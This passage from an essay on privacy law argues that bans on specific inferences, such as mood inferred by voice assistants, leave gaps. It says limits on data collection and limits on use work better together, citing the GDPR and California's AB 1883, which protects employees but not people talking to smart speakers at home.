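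Laws that restrict inferences are hard to write. Nearly everything a voice assistant does is an inference, including its guess that "play something quiet" means piano music, so legislators have to list the inferences they want to restrict. Any list will leave something out, and the GDPR's list omits mood. A ban on inferring sadness might also miss software trained to predict from callers' voices who will buy, without inferring sadness first.

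The two approaches therefore work better together. Limits on collection and storage suit recordings that people can't easily control, such as a year of nightly EEG or of conversations picked up by a watch that listens all day. Limits on use suit conclusions that can hurt people, such as an employer's guess about an applicant's mental health, whether it came from a headband or a telephone interview. AB 1883 combines both kinds of limit for employees in California, but those employees have no equivalent protection when they talk to their own smart speakers at home.
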